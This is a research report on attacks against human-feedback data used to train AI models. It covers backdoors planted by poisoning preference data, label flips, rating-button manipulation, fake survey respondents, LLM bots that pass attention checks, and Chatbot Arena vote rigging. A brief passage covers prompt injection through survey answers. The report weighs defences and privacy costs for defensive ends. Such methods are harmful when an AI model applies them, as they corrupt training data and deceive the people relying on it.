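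With RLHF, the attack worked only when both the reward model's preference pairs and the fine-tuning data were poisoned. Altering 5% of the pairs had almost no effect alone, but when the fine-tuning data was poisoned too, the backdoor appeared in the larger models. This casts doubt on the 5% figure from 2023, because Rando and Tramèr also put altered records into the fine-tuning data, for simplicity, although they state that their attack works without them. The two studies used different models and measures. Sanderson and colleagues counted harmful answers by inspection, while Rando and Tramèr compared scores from a clean reward model. The newer result suggests that five dishonest annotators in 100 may not be enough to plant a backdoor if the collector supplies only preference labels.

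When the attacker used the same phrase in both training stages, poisoning each stage strengthened the effect of poisoning the other. In a test with two attackers using different phrases, the phrase from preference training had the stronger effect. An attacker therefore gains most from access to both datasets, which is another reason to get them from separate suppliers. A final round of training on trusted preference data also helps, but it suppresses a backdoor without removing it, so poisoned data in a later update could bring it back.

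A model trained with DPO can also learn a false preference without acting on it. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) built poisoned datasets that raise a model's test scores, which gives developers a reason to use them. After supervised fine-tuning, the planted behaviour appeared in 82% to 100% of test cases. They then tried DPO, with 10% of the pairs training the model to take a negative view of AI whenever it came up. On new prompts about AI, one model took a negative view 30% of the time and another 7%, compared with 1% before training.

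Yet after training, both models gave the planted answer a higher probability than its rival on about 99% of the poisoned pairs. Wu and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because DPO rewards a difference between two answers, which a model can produce by making the losing answer far less likely while still almost never writing the winning one. They ran each test only once. Still, changing the opinions a chatbot expresses on a topic is closer to what a manipulator of value data would want than planting a secret phrase that unlocks harmful instructions. In this test, poisoning 10% of the pairs achieved little.

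### Chosen label flips and robust training

An attacker with access to a finished dataset can reverse selected labels without changing the text. Yang and colleagues treat this as choosing which existing comparisons to reverse so that the resulting shifts add up to the change the attacker wants. Finding the best set is computationally hard in general. In tests on the Reddit data, their faster search method worked much better when the comparisons were less alike.

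They also derive a minimum number of flips. Let g be the total pull that the honest labels would exert on a model that already behaved as the attacker wants. One flip can cancel at most 2β of this pull, so the attacker needs at least

‖g‖ / (2β)

flips, where ‖g‖ is the size of the pull. This is a lower limit, and the real number may be much higher. It does show what protects a dataset, namely honest labels that disagree with the attacker's aim.

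Several versions of DPO are meant to tolerate wrong labels. Fu and colleagues compared some of them on Llama 2 7B, using poison that made answers less helpful or less harmless when a trigger was present. Ordinary DPO lost 30.0 points on average. rDPO, which is designed for random label errors, lost 28.6, so it gave almost no protection. IPO, which limits how closely the model fits the training pairs, reduced the loss to 22.7, but the poisoned model also differed more from a clean one when the trigger was absent.

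The weak result for rDPO is understandable, since it is designed to correct random errors, which point in no particular direction. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes a defence against labels that an attacker has chosen. It ranks all pairs by how much flipping their labels would change training, then removes the top K, where K is the largest number of flips the collector expects. A softer version keeps these pairs but gives them less weight. Neither version is designed to identify which labels are false.

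For the simple models in the proofs, removing pairs limits how far any K flips can move training. The limit accounts for the harm from surviving flips and the harm from discarding good data. In experiments on three preference datasets, removal helped most when the attacker had concentrated on the most influential pairs. The collector must also guess K, and guessing too high discards good data for no benefit.

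The method may work poorly on value data. A flip has the most effect when the two answers differ most, and every pair in the survey contrasts an answer defending yes with one defending no. If all pairs have similar scores, removing some leaves an attacker with equally useful targets. If the scores vary, the defence removes the pairs with the sharpest contrast. Zhang and colleagues found that models learned values only when the candidate answers differed in this way, so the defence could delete the comparisons the collector most needs.

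### One user with a rating button

Anyone with an account can give a model's answers a thumbs-up, without the contract an annotator needs. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) asked whether one ordinary user could change a model using only prompts and ratings. The user cannot write the model's answers, but she can use prompts that sometimes lead it to produce a false statement, and approve the answer whenever it does. If the developer later trains on these ratings, the model may become more likely to make the false statement in other people's conversations.

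The researchers simulated the ratings and used them to train Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They mostly used a method that learns from single ratings of approval or disapproval. In the basic test, the attacker supplied 200 of the 2,000 records. When the trained model had to choose between a true and a false statement about an invented animal, it picked the false one up to 65% of the time, compared with 5% before. For false financial news, the figure rose from 34% to 81%. General knowledge scores barely changed, so a routine test of the model's abilities would not have revealed the attack.

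The results were much weaker when the model answered freely. With up to 5,000 records, as many as 40% of them false, it went back to its earlier knowledge about the invented animal and the financial news. In a preliminary test with 10,000 records, half of them false, it gave the planted content in 16% of answers. Insecure code was an exception, appearing in 60% of free answers after only 200 false ratings. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to teach it a new fact. With DPO, the attack affected about 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of free ones.

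Moral opinions may resemble the code more than the invented animal, because a chatbot can already argue either side of most moral questions. The experiments did not test this. The researchers also assumed that the developer trains directly on unfiltered ratings, whereas OpenAI used its users' clicks as one signal among several. The researchers got GPT-5, a much stronger model, to produce the false statement in 43% of attempts, but they did not train it on the ratings. Their results show that the attack can work on small models, but not how many clicks it would take to change a commercial chatbot.

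### Whether the number or the share matters

Gathering additional honest judgements protects a collector against an attack that needs a fixed share of the data, but not against one that needs only a fixed number of records. Hillel and colleagues found that the number mattered more than the share in their multiple-choice tests. A hundred false ratings about financial news, mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones, still produced a 73% success rate. The researchers cite Souly and colleagues (2025), who concluded that the number of poisoned samples an attacker needs stays nearly constant as training data grow.

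Other evidence suggests that the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned examples. Yang and colleagues cite a proof by Nika and colleagues (2025) that the number of pairs an attacker must add to a preference dataset grows in proportion to the dataset's size. Rando and Tramèr also concluded that the share matters more. With 3% of the data poisoned, a second pass over the data doubled the number of times the model was trained on the poisoned prompts, but the backdoor remained weaker than at 5%. Many of the other experiments cannot show which matters more, because they vary the amount of poison in a dataset of fixed size, so the number and the share rise together.

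The findings are compatible if the difficulty of an attack depends on how much honest data opposes the change. Hillel and colleagues suspect that ordinary ratings did not weaken their attack because almost none of them concerned its subject. On the assisted-dying question, by contrast, an attacker would have to reverse 4,001 labels instead of 2,001 if the survey had 20,000 participants who split in the same proportions. Adding a million ratings of something unrelated, such as cookery advice, would make little difference to either figure.

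The number of honest labels on each contested subject is therefore a better guide to safety than the size of the dataset. The survey has 10,000 honest labels on every question. In Community Alignment, annotators wrote most of the prompts themselves, so a rare moral subject might appear in only a handful of comparisons, and one person may have written and rated all of them. A collector can reduce this risk by sending prompts on rare subjects to several other annotators.

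Limiting each person's influence helps in both cases. The survey already does this, because everybody answers 50 questions once. For a rating button, a developer could count at most ten ratings from each account in a training round, so an attacker who needs 100 ratings would have to use ten accounts. Hillel and colleagues did not test such a cap, and it would work only as well as the collector's defences against fake accounts. The cap also requires a record of which ratings came from the same person. Anthropic separates feedback from the user's ID before using it, so it would have to apply the cap before that separation.

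Participants' written answers may contain instructions meant to steer a language model that reads them. If the model summarises thousands of answers together, one such instruction might distort the whole summary. If the model reads each answer separately and can return only a category from a fixed list, the instruction can affect only how that answer is categorised.

### Annotators who exaggerate

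Strategic participants are harder to deal with than saboteurs, because they are real people with sincere views and a legitimate claim to influence the result. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows how such participants can gain by exaggerating. In an example adapted from the paper, two annotators help to choose between two chatbot styles. One annotator cares only about frankness and the other only about gentleness. The balanced style scores 0.5 on both qualities, while the blunt style scores 0.75 on frankness and 0 on gentleness.

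If both annotators are honest, the balanced style gives a total satisfaction of 1 and the blunt style gives 0.75, so the collector chooses the balanced one. If the first annotator instead pretends to dislike gentleness as much as she likes frankness, her reported satisfaction with the balanced style falls to 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and the reported total falls to 0.5. The blunt style still scores 0.75, so the collector chooses it. Her real satisfaction rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the other annotator's drops from 0.5 to 0.

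An annotator can gain by inventing a strong opinion on something she does not care about. The researchers prove that, under one published method of combining annotators' preferences, a single person who does this can make the result almost as bad as possible, however many others are honest. This worst case requires a particular set of options and opinions. It also requires a method that adds up strengths of preference, so that one exaggerated preference can outweigh many moderate ones. Participants in the survey have much less room to exaggerate, because each gives only one yes or no per question.

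A method is *strategyproof* if no participant can do better by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k annotators, any strategyproof method can in the worst case achieve only 1/k of the satisfaction that the best choice would give, which is 1% for 100 annotators. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which shows, in essence, that a voting rule nobody can manipulate must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Both kinds of rule can ignore what nearly everyone wants.

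The researchers avoid this result by also assuming that the chatbot's qualities can vary independently, so that it could be made franker without becoming less gentle. They then estimate a separate set of weights for each annotator and take the median weight for each quality. Suppose five people's weights for frankness are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 9. The median is 3, and it stays at 3 if the last person claims 900, whereas the average rises from 3.8 to 182. A minority of saboteurs cannot push the median outside the range of the honest weights.

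Kleine Buening and colleagues call the result approximately strategyproof, because errors in estimating each person's weights leave a small incentive to misreport. With d qualities and n comparisons per person, this incentive shrinks in proportion to √(d/n). The loss of satisfaction has a limit that depends on

√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

leaving out constants, logarithms and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the possible answers. More annotators reduce the first term but increase the second, unless each of them also makes many more comparisons. For 100 annotators and 10 qualities, bringing the second term down to 0.1 would take 10 million comparisons from each person. Annotators for Community Alignment made about 65 each. The formula gives an upper limit, so real losses could be far smaller, but at realistic sizes the proof offers no useful assurance.

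The median also ignores how strongly people feel. If three of five annotators give a quality a weight of 0 and the other two give it 10, the median is 0. The two may be exaggerating, or they may belong to a minority for whom the issue matters greatly, and the collector cannot tell which from the labels alone. To apply the rule, the collector must also calculate and store a profile of each annotator's values, which is not needed to train an ordinary reward model on pooled labels.

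## Fake and duplicate participants

A cap on ratings per account limits a person's influence only if each account belongs to a different person. In a *Sybil attack*, one party poses as many participants, so the collector counts the same opinion many times.

Fake participation takes several forms, which call for different defences. A person with many accounts may answer every survey herself, usually to collect several payments. A person who pastes AI text may have only one account, but the judgement recorded as hers is partly a chatbot's. A fully automated respondent is a program that completes the survey without human involvement. An organised campaign tries to shift a particular result, and may use hired people, duplicate accounts or programs.

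Someone who pastes AI text into their only survey response still counts once, so this isn't a Sybil attack. A program becomes part of a Sybil attack when its operator runs it under several identities. A campaign can consist entirely of real people who each vote once. If a trade union asks its members to join a Polis conversation, the members who join are using the tool as intended, and a filter that deletes sudden bursts of similar votes would wrongly exclude them.

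### How many fake answers change a result

Suppose 1,500 people answer a poll and a proposal leads by 2 points, with 765 in favour and 735 against. An attacker who adds 31 fake participants, all opposed, changes the result to 766 against and 765 in favour. If the attacker could alter stored answers instead, 16 would be enough, because each change moves a vote from one side to the other.

To reverse a result by adding participants, an attacker needs slightly more fakes than the lead multiplied by the number of real participants. The assisted-dying question in the survey of 10,000 is therefore fairly safe, since its 40-point lead would take 4,001 fakes to overturn. But each fake participant answers all 50 questions, so the same 201 fakes could reverse the result of every question with a lead of 2 points or less. Results for small groups take even fewer fakes to reverse. If the poll of 1,500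 included 150 people under 30 who split by the same 2 points, four fakes claiming to be under 30 would reverse that group's result.

In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) made a similar calculation for seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. The polls had 1,599 respondents on average, and adding between 10 and 52 fake respondents would have changed which candidate was ahead. That range corresponds to leads of roughly 0.6 to 3.3 points. Putting the new leader ahead by more than the poll's margin of error would have taken 55 to 97 fake respondents. These larger figures appear to use the margin for one candidate's share, but the margin for the gap between two candidates is nearly twice as wide, so that many fake respondents would not convince a careful analyst that the new leader was really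 ahead.

Averaging several polls gives only limited protection against fake respondents. In Westwood's simulation of a close race, an attacker added fewer than 30 fake respondents to each sample of 1,500 in five out of ten polls. This turned a narrow lead in the average into an apparent tie without making any single poll look unusual.

### The dispute over automated respondents

Westwood also built a program that uses a commercial language model to complete online surveys as an invented American. He tested it 300 times on each of 20 attention checks, which are questions that anyone reading properly should get right. It made 10 errors in 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8%. At that rate, a survey with five such checks would catch fewer than one in a hundred of these programs.

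An operator could also steer the answers. Without political instructions, 38% of the invented respondents preferred the Republican candidate for president in 2028. This share rose to 97% when Westwood told the program to favour the Republicans and fell to 1% when the instruction favoured the Democrats. Pollsters often adjust a sample so that each party has its proper share of respondents, but this would not remove the bias, because the party affiliations that the program reported hardly changed. The program also correctly identified what an experiment was testing in 85% of trials in one version and 96% in another, so it might give researchers the result they hoped for.

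Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, dispute that AI contamination of surveys is real and substantial. They argue that Westwood and related papers conflate three things: people who get help from a chatbot, programs that complete a survey after a person gives them the link, and programs that operate inside a platform's participant pool without human help. Westwood showed only that a program can complete a survey from a link. On a platform such as Prolific or CloudResearch, it would also need an account with a believable history and have to get past checks on devices and on patterns across many surveys. Rothschild and colleagues say none of these papers tested whether a program could get past those checks.

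Rothschild and colleagues also question a follow-up paper in which Westwood and Frederick reported how many respondents seemed to have used AI. They found no indication that Westwood and Frederick had first applied the established ways to discourage and detect AI use, so the reported rate is probably higher than most researchers would see. The follow-up did not include its questionnaire, sampling plan or analysis, and Westwood withheld the program's code. Without these, outsiders cannot tell whether the findings reflect AI use or a flaw in the method. Rothschild and colleagues fear that exaggerated claims will divert resources from the real problems that AI causes for surveys, and damage trust in methods that are largely safe from those problems.

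*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which published Westwood's article, rejected the reply in May 2026. The reply discloses that one of its five authors works for Prolific and that Rothschild used to advise the company. Prolific sells access to participants, so it has a commercial interest in researchers' trust.

Their main distinction is still sound. Westwood acknowledges that an attacker would have to create accounts and get the polling company to select them. Withholding the code is a reasonable precaution for a tool that could corrupt polls, although it prevents others from checking the 99.8% figure. The reply describes the platforms' defences but does not measure how well they work. It also does not affect the arithmetic, since 31 false answers reverse a 2-point lead whether people or programs write them.

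### How common AI answers are

Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that a team led by Andrew Gordon, the Prolific employee who co-wrote the reply, examined about 4,800 survey responses from 12 companies and found likely AI text in fewer than 1%. The team also found it in about 16% of 400 responses from a 13th supplier, Amazon Mechanical Turk. The suspicious responses were poor, but when the team gave chatbots the same survey, they did better than people on nearly every measure. Gordon concludes that the suspicious responses probably came from the kind of simple scripted bots that have existed for decades.

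Prolific funded this study and built the detection tool it used. Westwood, who declined to take part, pointed out that the company has a financial stake and that outsiders cannot examine the tool. In a trial, the tool correctly classified all 125 AI-completed surveys and all 124 human ones. However, a tool that wrongly flags 2.4% of people would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of making no mistakes on 124 of them, and 2.4% is more than the share of responses the tool flagged at the 12 companies. The trial also used known chatbots, so it does not show how the tool would perform against a program designed to avoid detection.

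Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used the chatbot at least weekly to the workers' records on the platform. Of 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026, 7,100 (1%) involved AI help, and the rate did not rise detectably over that period. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but 21 of them produced 64% of the assisted submissions, an average of more than 200 each.

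The researchers also surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers without selecting for ChatGPT use. Of those asked directly, 11% said they had used AI to help with a study. The rest saw a list of statements and reported only how many were true, so nobody could tell which ones applied to them. This method gave an estimate of 14%, which was not significantly different from 11%.

About 55% of the assisted submissions included chatbot output even for a subjective answer, such as an attitude or a preference. If 1% of the 1,500 people in the poll had ChatGPT answer for them, 15 answers would be affected. If the chatbot changed all 15 from in favour to against, the poll would be tied at 750 each, and one more changed answer would reverse the result. People who consult the same chatbot may well receive similar opinions, so their errors might not cancel out the way random clickers' errors would.

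The true rate could be higher or lower than 1%. Three-quarters of the workers also used other AI services more than once a month, and the researchers did not have those histories. Workers who cheat often may have been less willing to donate their records. But weekly ChatGPT users probably rely on AI more than the average Prolific worker does. The method is also better suited to finding people who ask a chatbot for help than separate programs that complete surveys by themselves, which would leave no trace in a worker's ChatGPT history.

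### Detecting fake respondents

An AI agent can cost less to run than a human participant is paid, although some researchers have argued that running such programs costs too much to be worthwhile. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, 2026) tested nine ready-made agents, each of which completed a survey 40 times. Three ran on the researchers' own computer and cost only electricity. The others cost between $0.04 and $1.81 per survey. Human participants had received £0.75, or about $1, for the same survey, so eight of the nine agents cost less. These figures exclude the computer, the time to set it up and the price of obtaining accounts.

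Each of the nine agents failed at least one check, but no check reliably caught them all. One commercial service for spotting automated traffic flagged none of the 360 runs. Another caught two agents every time but never caught three others. A collector therefore needs several checks of different kinds.

Written answers separated agents from people better than timing, mouse actions or ratings did. However, Rilla and colleagues compared the average agent with the average person, so their results do not show how often a collector would misjudge a single answer. The larger commercial models also wrote more like people than the small ones did, and models have improved since these tests in January and February 2026. The researchers advise collectors to keep and analyse open text. In a moral survey, open text is also the data most likely to reveal who wrote it, so keeping it gives collectors more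 sensitive material to protect.

Careless respondents were distorting opinion polls before AI agents were able to. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) describes a 2023 poll by *The Economist* and YouGov that made international news by reporting that one in five young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth. That figure was almost certainly wrong. The poll was opt-in, meaning it used people recruited online, often for pay. Such polls attract bogus respondents, who click through as fast as possible to collect the reward. They tend to say yes to everything, which greatly inflates the measured support for any rare and extreme view.

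*No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) compared three ways of removing bogus respondents from a sample of 11,114 American adults surveyed just after the 2024 election. The first used trap questions about things that almost nobody has done, such as visiting the International Space Station, which 10% claimed to have done. The second used a commercial prescreening service that asked its own short questions and examined each person's device and location. The third asked for a name and address and kept only people who appeared in a commercial database of registered voters. The table shows the sample before and after each method.

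| Measure | No screening | Trap questions | Prescreening | Voter database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents kept | 11,114 | 9,151 | 5,745 | 3,977 |
| Answered yes to at least 10 of 15 questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Gave an irrelevant, nonsensical or probably AI-written answer | 12% | 7% | 5% | About 12% |
| Average gain for an answer from being listed first | 7 points | 3 points | 4 points | 9 points |
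| Harris's lead over Trump | 0 points | 3 points | 6 points | 7 points |

Trap questions and prescreening improved the data by about the same amount, but prescreening rejected nearly half the sample. Mercer could not determine how many of the rejected people were genuine. Both methods also rejected people who said they were Hispanic more often than white respondents, by 22 and 19 percentage points. Bogus respondents often claim to be Hispanic or young, perhaps because researchers look for members of those groups, so the difference does not show that real Hispanic respondents are careless. Still, these methods may reject many real members of a minority the collector wants to hear from, along with the impostors.

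Trump won the real election by about 2 points, and the last row of the table shows that every cleaning method moved the estimate further from that margin. Harris's supporters were overrepresented among the genuine respondents, while bogus respondents mostly claimed to have voted for Trump, probably because he had won. Before cleaning, these two errors had partly cancelled out. Most moral questions have no official result to compare with, so a collector could not discover that errors were cancelling out in this way.

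How well trap questions work also depends on the kind of fake participant. Westwood's program did not claim an impossible experience in any trial, so questions about space travel would have removed careless people but left the program in the sample.

### Rigged votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns these votes into a score for each model using the Bradley-Terry formula described earlier. A high rank is valuable publicity, which gives developers a motive to cheat.

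Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, simulated vote rigging on about 1.7 million past votes for 129 models to avoid corrupting the live site. An attacker who votes dishonestly only when the favoured model appears makes slow progress, because each of the site's more than 190 models appears in only about 1% of comparisons. Earlier researchers estimated that gaining one place in the ranking this way took over 10,000 votes.

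Min and colleagues needed only hundreds of false votes to raise a model's ranking. The ranking formula fits all the scores together, so an attacker can use every vote, including those between two other models. Such a vote can, for example, lower a rival just above the favoured model. With 20,000 false votes, this approach raised a model by about 10 places on average, compared with 4 for the simpler attack. The attacker has to recognise which models wrote the answers, and the researchers' classifier identified the right model out of 25 about 79% of the time. In a more realistic simulation with those 25 models and fewer past votes, two versions of the attack gained 5 and 3 places on average.

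The earlier distinction between the number of false records and their share helps explain why so few votes matter among 1.7 million. The average model had taken part in only about 26,000 comparisons. If two neighbouring models have almost equal scores, a few false votes can reverse their order, just as 31 answers can reverse the result of a close poll.

The researchers tested three defences. The first suspended accounts that cast the same vote many times in a row. This removed 80% of the gain from one simple attack but would not affect an attacker who varied the votes. The second looked for accounts that voted differently from ordinary users. It exposed some attackers, but its success rate fell to 20% against an attacker who mixed in ordinary votes, and that attacker kept most of the gain.

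The third defence discarded surprising votes, whichever account cast them. If past results gave one model at least a 70% chance of winning, the site would delete any vote for the other. The more efficient attacks still gained six or seven places. This filter would also delete honest votes, since a model with a 70% chance of winning should lose 30% of the time. In the survey of 10,000, the same rule would come close to deleting the answers of the 3,000 people who oppose assisted dying, so a collector of moral judgements should not use it.

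Limiting the number of votes from each IP address helps most against attacks that need many votes. With a limit of ten a day, an attacker with one address would need nearly three years to cast 10,000 votes, but only 50 days to cast 500. An attacker with many addresses would need less time. To enforce the limit, the site must store addresses, as Sitra does for its Polis surveys. The limit can also block honest voters who share a connection at a university or an office.

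### Recruitment and payment

A collector can avoid most of these problems through *probability sampling*, which means selecting people at random from a list that covers nearly everyone instead of letting them sign up. Pew Research Center, the American research organisation where Mercer works, draws home addresses at random and first contacts people by post. Nobody can volunteer, so an attacker cannot add 31 accounts. Westwood also considers samples drawn from addresses or random telephone numbers likely to be immune to the attack. A selected participant could still ask a chatbot for answers, but would count only once.

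The method also removes most of the financial motive. In a hypothetical example from Pew Research Center, a fraudster runs five automated accounts on opt-in sites, each completing 200 surveys a day at $1 each, and earns $30,000 a month. A platform might well notice accounts this active. A member of Pew's own panel completes fewer than two surveys a month for an average of $11 each, so cheating would bring in at most $22 a month. Low earnings would not deter political attackers, who would be willing to pay to take part, but random selection keeps them out.

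Probability sampling is expensive, and it doesn't suit every system. A Polis conversation is meant to be open to anyone who cares about the subject, and a chatbot's rating button has to work for whoever is using the chatbot. The operators of these systems could put the same questions to a small random sample and compare the results. With 1,500 people, however, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points, so the comparison would expose a crude campaign but not one that shifted the result by a point or two. Pollsters who sample by post also know which household each participant belongs to, which they wouldn't need to know for an anonymous online survey.

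Payment rules could discourage cheating, but at present they hardly do. Sehgal and colleagues found that researchers approved payment for 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions, about the same as for unassisted ones. Workers were paid in all 60 cases where their chats showed that the study had banned AI. Prolific's optional detector examines only written answers, but about half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other short answers.

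Stricter refusals would unfairly deny pay to more honest workers. Suppose 1% of 10,000 submissions are AI-assisted, and a detector catches all 100 of them but also flags 2% of the honest ones. It would flag 198 honest submissions, so about two-thirds of the people who lost their pay would be honest. Sehgal and colleagues recommend looking for signs that accumulate across many studies by the same worker. This makes sense when so few workers are responsible for most of the cheating, but it requires the platform to keep a long history of each person's work.

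Collectors can more easily stop rewarding haste. Outlier, a platform on which freelancers evaluate and correct AI answers, offered bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours, according to worker interviews cited in The Straits Times' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance*. Even working all 24 hours, a worker would have about seven minutes per task. That pressure gives workers a reason to let a chatbot decide which answer is better, or to share their accounts.

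### Identity checks and their privacy cost

Asking participants to prove who they are, which seems the most direct way to stop one person from appearing as many, can exclude good respondents and still admit bogus ones. In Mercer's voter-database test, only 49% of respondents agreed to give their name and address, and the database contained a match for 73% of those, which left 36% of the sample. The people who refused were mostly good respondents, judging by the 3% who said yes to ten or more questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed. Some bogus respondents gave details that matched a real voter, possibly someone else.

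The check therefore removed people who valued their privacy and kept some who were willing to lie. The survey asked about politics and everyday life. A questionnaire about abortion or religious doubt would probably drive away more people, especially those with the most to lose from exposure. A stricter check, with a passport and a live video, should be harder to pass with another person's details, but participants would have to reveal even more about themselves.

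Even a successful identity check shows only who opened the account. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI-training work. According to taz's *Ausbeutung in der Tech-Branche*, a report on the same investigation, sellers offer accounts for Outlier, CrowdGen, Echolabs and Prolific. These platforms pay according to the worker's country, so someone in a poor country can earn more through an account registered in a rich one. Outlier asks for identity and tax numbers at sign-up, but accounts are still sold.

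Most account buyers presumably want better pay and don't mean to distort the data, but their judgements are still recorded under the wrong person and country. For a dataset like Community Alignment, which compares the values of people in five countries, this error could be worse than a careless answer. A buyer with several accounts would also defeat the rule of sending each comparison to different annotators, which the previous section recommended as a defence against false labels from real annotators.

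If people can transfer their accounts, a platform has a reason to check faces again after sign-up. Outlier does this, and its checks are now in legal dispute. On 27 October 2026 the European privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Outlier's owner, the American company Scale AI. The Standard's *Data rights group takes aim at AI platform Scale* reports that two were filed in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. More than 900,000 freelancers work through Outlier for customers including Meta, OpenAI and Google.

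According to the complaints, workers must send an identity document and a video of their face to Persona, an identity-verification company, and must repeat the check without being told why. Clubic's *L'américain Scale AI est accusé de surveiller les contractuels français* adds that Persona can also collect location, device details, addresses and credit data, and that noyb considers the system disproportionate. Outlier's privacy policy allows it to keep identity data for up to two years after a worker last used the service, according to volny.centrum.cz's *Trénují umělou inteligenci, ale někdo sleduje i je* (2026). Article 9 of the GDPR, which protects data about beliefs, also covers biometric data used to identify someone. A platform that checks faces before collecting moral judgements therefore holds two kinds of specially protected data about the same person.

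The complaints also describe up to 19 trackers, which recorded keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds during work. The Paris research group DiPLab found that the resulting file could be turned into a video of a whole session. Such a video could show an opinion that an annotator typed and then deleted. Some trackers belonged to TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook, and noyb says they received contact details and internet addresses that could be used for targeted advertising. The transfer does not prove that anyone used the data this way, as volny.centrum.cz points out. Four workers asked Outlier for copies of their data between December 2025 and May 2026, and according to the complaints, none received an answer.

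Scale AI called the claims "unfounded and inaccurate", according to The Straits Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*. The company says it discloses its practices, obtains workers' consent and uses standard tools to verify identities, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people correctly. A separate tool records screen activity on certain projects, and workers switch it on themselves. Scale also says it does not sell workers' personal data or use it to train customers' models.

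The trade in accounts supports Scale's claim that it needs some way to check identity, but it does not justify every practice in the complaints. Trackers from TikTok and Facebook, for example, have no obvious role in confirming who is working. Consent is also a weak defence, because the GDPR requires it to be freely given and a worker who refuses the face check cannot earn money on the platform. *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) leaves open whether regulators in four countries will fine a company with no base in the EU. The GDPR applies to foreign companies that monitor people in the EU, but regulators may struggle to collect fines from them.

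Checking identities also increases what a thief can steal. If the survey of 10,000 verified passports, a thief could get participants' identities and documents useful for fraud, rather than just the answers they would get if it used codes and never asked for names. Thieves have already stolen identity documents from the annotation company Mercor.

The collector can reduce the harm from identity checks by never holding the identity documents. A separate organisation could check each person once, delete the evidence and issue a digital token that is good for one entry to the survey. Cryptographers have designed tokens that even the issuer cannot connect to their later use, so neither organisation could match a name to an answer from the token alone. This would make it much harder for one person to register many times, but it would not stop people from selling their tokens or letting a chatbot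 answer for them.

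## Break-ins and leaks of stored value data

A collector can lose control of stored judgements and identity records in several ways. In an *intrusion*, someone gets past a barrier, for example by logging in to the survey's database with a stolen password. In an *accidental exposure*, the collector or a supplier leaves the data where outsiders can open them without getting past any barrier. In *misuse*, staff or suppliers who are allowed to see the data use them for something participants did not agree to. In *compelled disclosure*, a court or government agency legally requires the collector to hand over data.

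These events also differ in how much anyone can find out afterwards. An intruder who downloads files often leaves traces in the system's logs, and a court order usually leaves a public record. An employee who looks up one participant's answers may do nothing the system would flag as unusual. If a folder was open to everyone, its owner may never learn who copied it.

### The Mercor breach

In March 2026 attackers broke into the annotation company Mercor, whose customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. They got in through LiteLLM, a free software library that connects programs to AI services. This was a *supply-chain attack*, in which the attacker tampers with a product to reach its users.

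LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that two tampered versions of LiteLLM appeared on 24 March on PyPI, the main download site for Python software. PyPI blocked them after about 40 minutes. The added code searched computers for cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials, and sent them to a web address resembling LiteLLM's own. Organisations that had locked their installation to an older version were not affected. LiteLLM believes the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner it used to check its own software. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) links the tampering to a hacking group called TeamPCP.

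Mercor told affected contractors in its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) that the intruder had access to some of its systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded data. This access seems to have lasted days longer than the malicious versions of LiteLLM were available. Stolen credentials would explain this, since they keep working until their owner cancels them, but Mercor does not explain in the notice how the attackers got from LiteLLM to its files.

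By the end of March, an extortion gang called Lapsus$ claimed to have Mercor's data. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), citing TechCrunch, put the claimed total at about 4 terabytes, including 939 gigabytes of source code. The law firm Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach* summarises a complaint that lists a further 211 gigabytes of candidate records, such as résumés and Social Security numbers, and about 3 terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents. The complaint takes these figures from public reporting. The Next Web (2026) presents the 4 terabytes as Mercor's finding, but Mercor's June statements give no total. Lapsus$ published samples, which Nolan describes as apparent Slack messages, internal tickets and two videos of contractors talking with Mercor's AI systems.

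Contractors began suing on 1 April. ClaimDepot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data* describes a complaint filed that day alleging that the attack exposed the data of more than 40,000 people. By 23 April Mercor faced at least seven class actions, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). The suits allege that the breach exposed recorded job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers. Plaintiffs also object to how Mercor used the data before the break-in, including sharing monitoring results with clients and training AI models on recorded interviews. A Texas suit listed by ComplianceHub.Wiki also names LiteLLM's maker and the compliance company Delve as defendants. Mercor calls the claims speculative and says it complies with the law.

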